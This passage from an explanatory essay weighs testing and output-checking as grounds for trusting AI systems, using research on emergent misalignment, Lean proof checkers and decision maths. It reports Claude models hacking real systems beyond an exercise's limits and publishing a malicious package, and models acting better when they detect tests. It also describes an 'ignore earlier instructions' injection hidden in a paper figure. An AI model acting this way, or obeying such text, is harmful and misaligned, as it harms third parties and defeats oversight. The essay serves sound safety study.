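$$\frac{P(B \mid R)}{P(G \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid B)}{P(R \mid G)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(G)}$$

If no test ever offered a saving that involved crossing a limit, both kinds of agent would produce the same clean record. The first fraction on the right would then be 1, and even 10,000 clean tests would not change the odds. Suppose instead that every test offers such a saving and the bad kind of agent takes it 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, 30 clean results would lower the chance that the agent is the bad kind from 10% to about 0.5%. The conditions in the tests can therefore matter much more than the number of tests.

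### One narrow lesson, many bad answers

Dispositions can also change in ways that nobody would think to test. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that no comment mentioned. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

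Its answers also changed on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

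Betley and colleagues also trained other models for comparison. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the user asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. That didn't produce similar misalignment either. The researchers therefore suggest that the cause is the intent the examples imply, since an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is acting against them.

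Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions, and another language model judged the answers, so 20% isn't an estimate of how often such a model would do harm in use. They accept that their tests may not predict practical harm.

Researchers have since found part of the mechanism. Several groups have linked the effect to "persona features", patterns of internal activity associated with a type of character, such as a villain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a group of these patterns in a model before any harmful training. Removing these patterns from the model's activity throughout the harmful training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The harmful examples seem to strengthen a character that the model can already imitate.

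The origin of these patterns is less clear. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates them, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on artificial requests and answers based on the same content did. This fits the idea that, to become misaligned, a model has to be trained on examples of an assistant behaving badly, not just on descriptions of bad behaviour.

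*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations of this kind for relying on subjectively defined changes to a model's internal activity. It also cites an argument that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment. If so, the result is surprising mostly because people expect narrow training to have narrow effects. The effect may also be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

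A small change to a model can make its whole track record out of date. A company that trains an assistant further on the company's code would naturally retest how well it programs, but might not retest its advice about marriage. Betley and colleagues also made models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request, so a test without that word would have missed the problem. Checking the training data may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that a misaligned model can pass its misalignment to another model through lists of numbers, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

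Retraining a scan classifier can make it less accurate, but it can still only choose among its four labels.

### When the exercise was real

Betley and colleagues didn't expect such broad misalignment, but they had trained their models on deliberately flawed examples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from that year in which Claude models, which had been trained for general use, broke into real systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but the testing company had set up the environment wrongly, so the models could reach the internet. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking.

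In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python software. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register, and eventually found a free email service that worked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. The model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

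Anthropic first reported three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and regarded them as closer to operational failures. It reasoned that if the models mistook the internet for a simulation, the main fault was in the set-up. After further tests, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it shouldn't have inferred so much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

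In one test, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but in its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% as such. So the model could recognise the evidence but discounted it once it was following its plan.

The researchers also restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, after editing what they saw:

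| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which it kept acting against the outside system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target company had existed for years | 67% |
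| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

The signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. A mistake about its surroundings therefore can't explain everything it did. Opus 4.7, which attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, had already written that the company was real. It seemed to assume that it had permission, and mostly held back when the evidence showed that it didn't.

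Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The faulty set-up can't fully explain such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

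Reminders helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message telling it to stay within the exercise, but only 40% of the time after it had taken three more turns. A firm that writes "don't delete anything important" at the start of a long task may be relying on an instruction whose effect fades.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Another program was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in normal use. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

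The history of Mythos 5 also shows why Manzini and colleagues apply their conditions to developers. Anthropic trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned. It had misjudged the evidence, and it had also weighed safety against having a product people would like.

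### Records made under test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean record is mainly evidence of how it behaves under test. A model with bad aims would then be nearly as likely to pass as one with good aims, so passing would hardly change the odds that a model's aims are good.

A test can also exaggerate the danger a model poses. In the simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly described the surroundings as simulated, so they might behave better on a real system. But the incidents show that a model can describe a real system as simulated, and a model that treats harm as acceptable in a simulation is then dangerous.

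Records from ordinary use partly avoid this problem, because the model is doing real work. But they may contain few cases in which a forbidden step would have helped. The firm could learn more from a test that closely resembles its own systems and in which the easiest way to save money is to delete backups that the agent must keep.

### Does talk of aims add anything?

A supporter of the rational choice account could reply that all this is still about behaviour. Durán and Pozzi describe the account as requiring only that the trustee regularly behaves as intended, whatever the reason. If the firm knew what its agent would do in every condition, knowing the agent's aims would not improve the firm's forecasts. On this view, "alignment" is just a name for good behaviour across many conditions, and people should drop the term and measure the behaviour.

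The reply is right that a forecast doesn't need goodwill or feelings, and that evidence about a disposition has to come from behaviour, usually, or sometimes from inside the model. But nobody can test every condition, and a claim about a disposition can help people predict what a model will do in the untested ones. "Opus 4.7 attacks if it takes itself to have permission" and "Opus 4.7 attacks unless the target is real" both fit its reluctance to question its task, but they imply different results when someone edits the transcript. The reruns supported the first. From that, the firm could predict that clear notices about permission would restrain such a model better than warnings that a system is real, even on systems where nobody had tried either.

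A claim about a model's aims is useful only if it rules out some behavior. If people explain every good action by good aims and every bad one by bad aims, they have only redescribed what the model did. Even a well-tested claim may stop being true after further training, as emergent misalignment shows.

"Aims" may also be the wrong word for much of what goes wrong. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Mythos 5 did have something like a goal, but the exercise had given it that goal, and the fault lay in what the model would do to reach it. The firm's agent could likewise have the same aim as the firm, a smaller bill, and still delete the backups. The firm should therefore focus less on what the agent is trying to achieve than on which limits it keeps to when they get in the way of its goal.

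## When can checking the output replace trust in the system?

The firm with the cloud agent could have the agent propose a list of deletions and ask an employee to read it before the agent deletes anything. The employee can cross out any backups without predicting what the agent will propose or knowing how it works, so the firm doesn't have to find out which limits the agent keeps to.

Checking the output can best replace trust when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone asks an assistant for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Finding them by hand takes a while, but if the assistant answers 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them and see that the answer is right. Even if the assistant were wrong nine times out of ten, its user would lose only the time spent on the wrong answers.

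### The threshold for relying on an answer

Suppose a right answer gains the user $G$, and acting on a wrong one costs $L$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, relying on it unchecked is worth on average

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

Not using the system is worth 0, so unchecked reliance pays when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

A bookkeeper might use an assistant to classify invoices for tax. If a right answer saves £10 of work and a wrong one costs £490 in penalties and corrections, the assistant must be right 98% of the time (490/500) for unchecked use to break even. At 97% accuracy, unchecked use loses an average of £5 per invoice (0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 490).

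Now suppose the bookkeeper can pay £4 for a check that catches every error, and can discard wrong answers at no further cost. Each invoice is then worth £5.70 on average (0.97 × £10 − £4).

| Chance the answer is right | Value unchecked | Value checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −£340 | −£1 | Don't use the assistant |
| 60% | −£190 | £2 | Check |
| 97% | −£5 | £5.70 | Check |
| 99% | £5 | £5.90 | Check |
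| 99.9% | £9.50 | £5.99 | Don't check |

The check lowers the accuracy the bookkeeper needs from 98% to 40%. Above about 99.2%, checking costs more than the errors it prevents.

Most checks miss some errors. If the assistant is 97% accurate and a £4 check catches only half of its errors, the bookkeeper loses an average of £1.65 per invoice and would do better without the assistant. The check has to catch at least 61% of errors to be worth using.

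Predictability can make checking cheaper by letting people check only the outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the invoices are domestic and half are foreign, and the assistant's 97% accuracy is the average of 99.5% on domestic invoices and 94.5% on foreign ones. If the bookkeeper checks only the foreign invoices, the average value rises from £5.70 to about £6.50. A hospital does something similar when it sends a radiologist only the scans that its classifier labels with low confidence.

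### How well people check

People skip even easy checks, such as taking a few minutes to look up whether a reference exists. An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, reported on Retraction Watch's page *‘Give this paper a good review’*, found that in 2023 about one paper in 2,828 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading.

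These figures don't measure what share of AI users check their references, because nobody knows how many false references authors removed before publication. But in every case the author, and presumably the reviewers and editors, let a false reference through. In one case where the cause is known, a medical ethics journal retracted a paper because its author had used generative AI to find sources and had not checked them.

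When a check requires judgement, people can fail at it even when they are trying. Many participants failed when they judged language models' answers in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study or corrected a model's apartment prices. The bookkeeper needs to know what share of errors a professional catches in their own work. None of these studies measured that share, but they give little reason to assume it is close to 100%.

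People could also ask a second model to check the output. This is cheaper than human review, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and someone may try to manipulate it. Retraction Watch describes a paper with an instruction hidden in one of its figures, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. The text told any language model reviewing the paper to ignore its earlier instructions and write a positive review. A human reviewer would probably not have noticed it, but a model could have read and followed it.

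### If everyone stops checking

The bookkeeper's calculation treats the assistant's accuracy as fixed, but developers may put less effort into safety if they know that nobody checks. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study this with a mathematical model that defines trust as checking less often. Developers choose between a safe product, which costs more to make, and an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others check every time and stop using it after a bad result, and a fourth group checks only occasionally after seeing enough good results. Over time, people copy the strategies that work best for those using them.

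Suppose a developer earns 10 per round from each user for 20 rounds. Making the product safe costs 3 per round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 1 per round. If users never check, a safe product earns 7 per round and an unsafe one earns 9. If they always check and leave after the first bad round, the unsafe product earns 9 once and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.45 per round.

Checking therefore makes safety profitable even when the penalty is small. But once every developer makes safe products, users who check get the same product as those who don't, and also pay for the checks. Users then have a reason to stop checking, and if they do, unsafe products become profitable again.

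Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that many people use, and safe products that many people use. The third requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally. They conclude that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough.

Their model assumes that a check reveals whether the developer's product is safe. A bookkeeper who confirms one invoice learns much less about the assistant. Checking answers can also protect the user without putting much pressure on the developer, since a careful user may correct the errors and keep paying.

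### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematics has the nearest thing to a check that catches every error. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because there are so many steps, a computer usually does the checking. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. It works roughly like this:

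1. A person or an AI system writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step doesn't follow, it rejects the proof.

Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a language model fails 999 times and then succeeds, the successful proof is as good as a mathematician's. A proof also avoids the main weaknesses of testing on sample cases. If a proof covers all whole numbers, nobody has to ask whether the tested numbers resemble those that will come up later.

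Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be a practical check on most mathematics. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic used AI to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians rushed to check it with a program Breitner had just finished. They could check the proof without first deciding how far to trust the AI that wrote it.

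### The withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements, among other changes. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

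Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. So the withdrawals don't show that Lean accepted a false proof. They aren't much evidence for Lean either, because all three came from a single error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. The better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if the code had covered that argument.

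A paper can also have Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader relying on the main result still has to check the written proof.

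### Does the statement say what was meant?

Even when the code does state a main theorem, it may not be the intended one. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all whole numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n \ge 3,\quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement is false in Lean because the whole numbers used here include 0, and the two sides are equal when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0. This mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean will reject every attempt to prove the statement.

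A statement that is true but too weak is dangerous. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but only requires its output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the proof checker Lean would accept the proof even though the program is useless. The programmer also needs to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

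An expert can usually spot such a mistake in a short statement, but some statements are very long, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of it that is 43.1 million lines long, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They also found a problem in a published human argument and had to use a different one.

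The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the rarest groups. Xena describes Axiom's proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, since a real group missing from the list would make the theorem false. But it doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally lets in too many groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

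### Errors in the checker

Proof checkers are software, so they can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof checker Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in its kernel. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted it, because the version used had an unrelated bug.

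Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that a second checker adds much, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura points out that the false proof needed a different bug in each checker, Lean's kernel and nanoda, and that nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would probably have caught the error, so the episode supports using a second checker more than Paulson allows.

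The usual argument for using two proof checkers doesn't apply when someone searches for a false proof that fools both. The argument is that if each checker wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both should accept only one in a million. An AI system rewarded for any accepted proof might learn to search for one that fools both, though Breitner has not seen an AI system try this without being asked.

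Lean's developers have responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, the checker that mathematicians used on the Riemann proof. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote both con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The official kernel checked this consistency proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler could still cause errors, so there is also a translation into another programming language. People can therefore rely on a checker written by an AI without taking Claude's word that it works, though they still depend on a lot of other software.

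Large proofs can also be hard to check in practice. Xena reports running out of memory while checking the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and finishing only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of using outside checkers doesn't scale to projects of this size.

### Proofs about software

Proofs can also replace some trust in programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in work by Anthropic and the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a much stronger guarantee than running the programs on a million inputs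 would give. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and a library that unpacks compressed files could have this property and still unpack them wrongly.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume. For example, engineers could have proved that the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software was safe at the velocities Ariane 4 could reach. The proof would have been valid, but the rocket would still have failed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about such proofs but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

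### Correct but not understood

A checked proof can show that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), they verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

Mathematicians still want to understand a proof even when a program can check it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on whether the author can explain the argument. People who only need the theorem to be true can do without the explanation,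 but they would probably need it to adapt the method to a new problem.

### When checking is not an option

A program can check few of a general assistant's answers, and many are hard for people to check too. Sometimes checking takes as much work as doing the task. To confirm a classifier's label straight away, a radiologist has to read the scan, which is the work the classifier was meant to save. A parent can ask a pharmacist whether the assistant is right about two medicines, but could have asked the pharmacist in the first place. In the bookkeeper example, using the system and checking its output can never be worthwhile if the check costs £10 or more.

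A partial check may take much less time but miss important errors. For example, a lawyer can quickly compare each sentence of a contract summary with the clause it describes, but has to read the whole contract to find out whether the summary left something out.

Some outputs also can't be checked before someone has to act on them. Nobody can confirm a five-year forecast of a patient's health before choosing a treatment, and the patient may never learn what would have happened under a different treatment. A self-driving car has to brake before a passenger could review its decision.

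An agent's work often combines these problems. The firm's employee can carefully review a list of 20 proposed deletions, but not thousands of small actions a day. The firm can check only the actions it can't undo, and let the agent work unchecked on copies of its files. It then has to identify the irreversible actions in advance and prevent the agent from taking them without approval.
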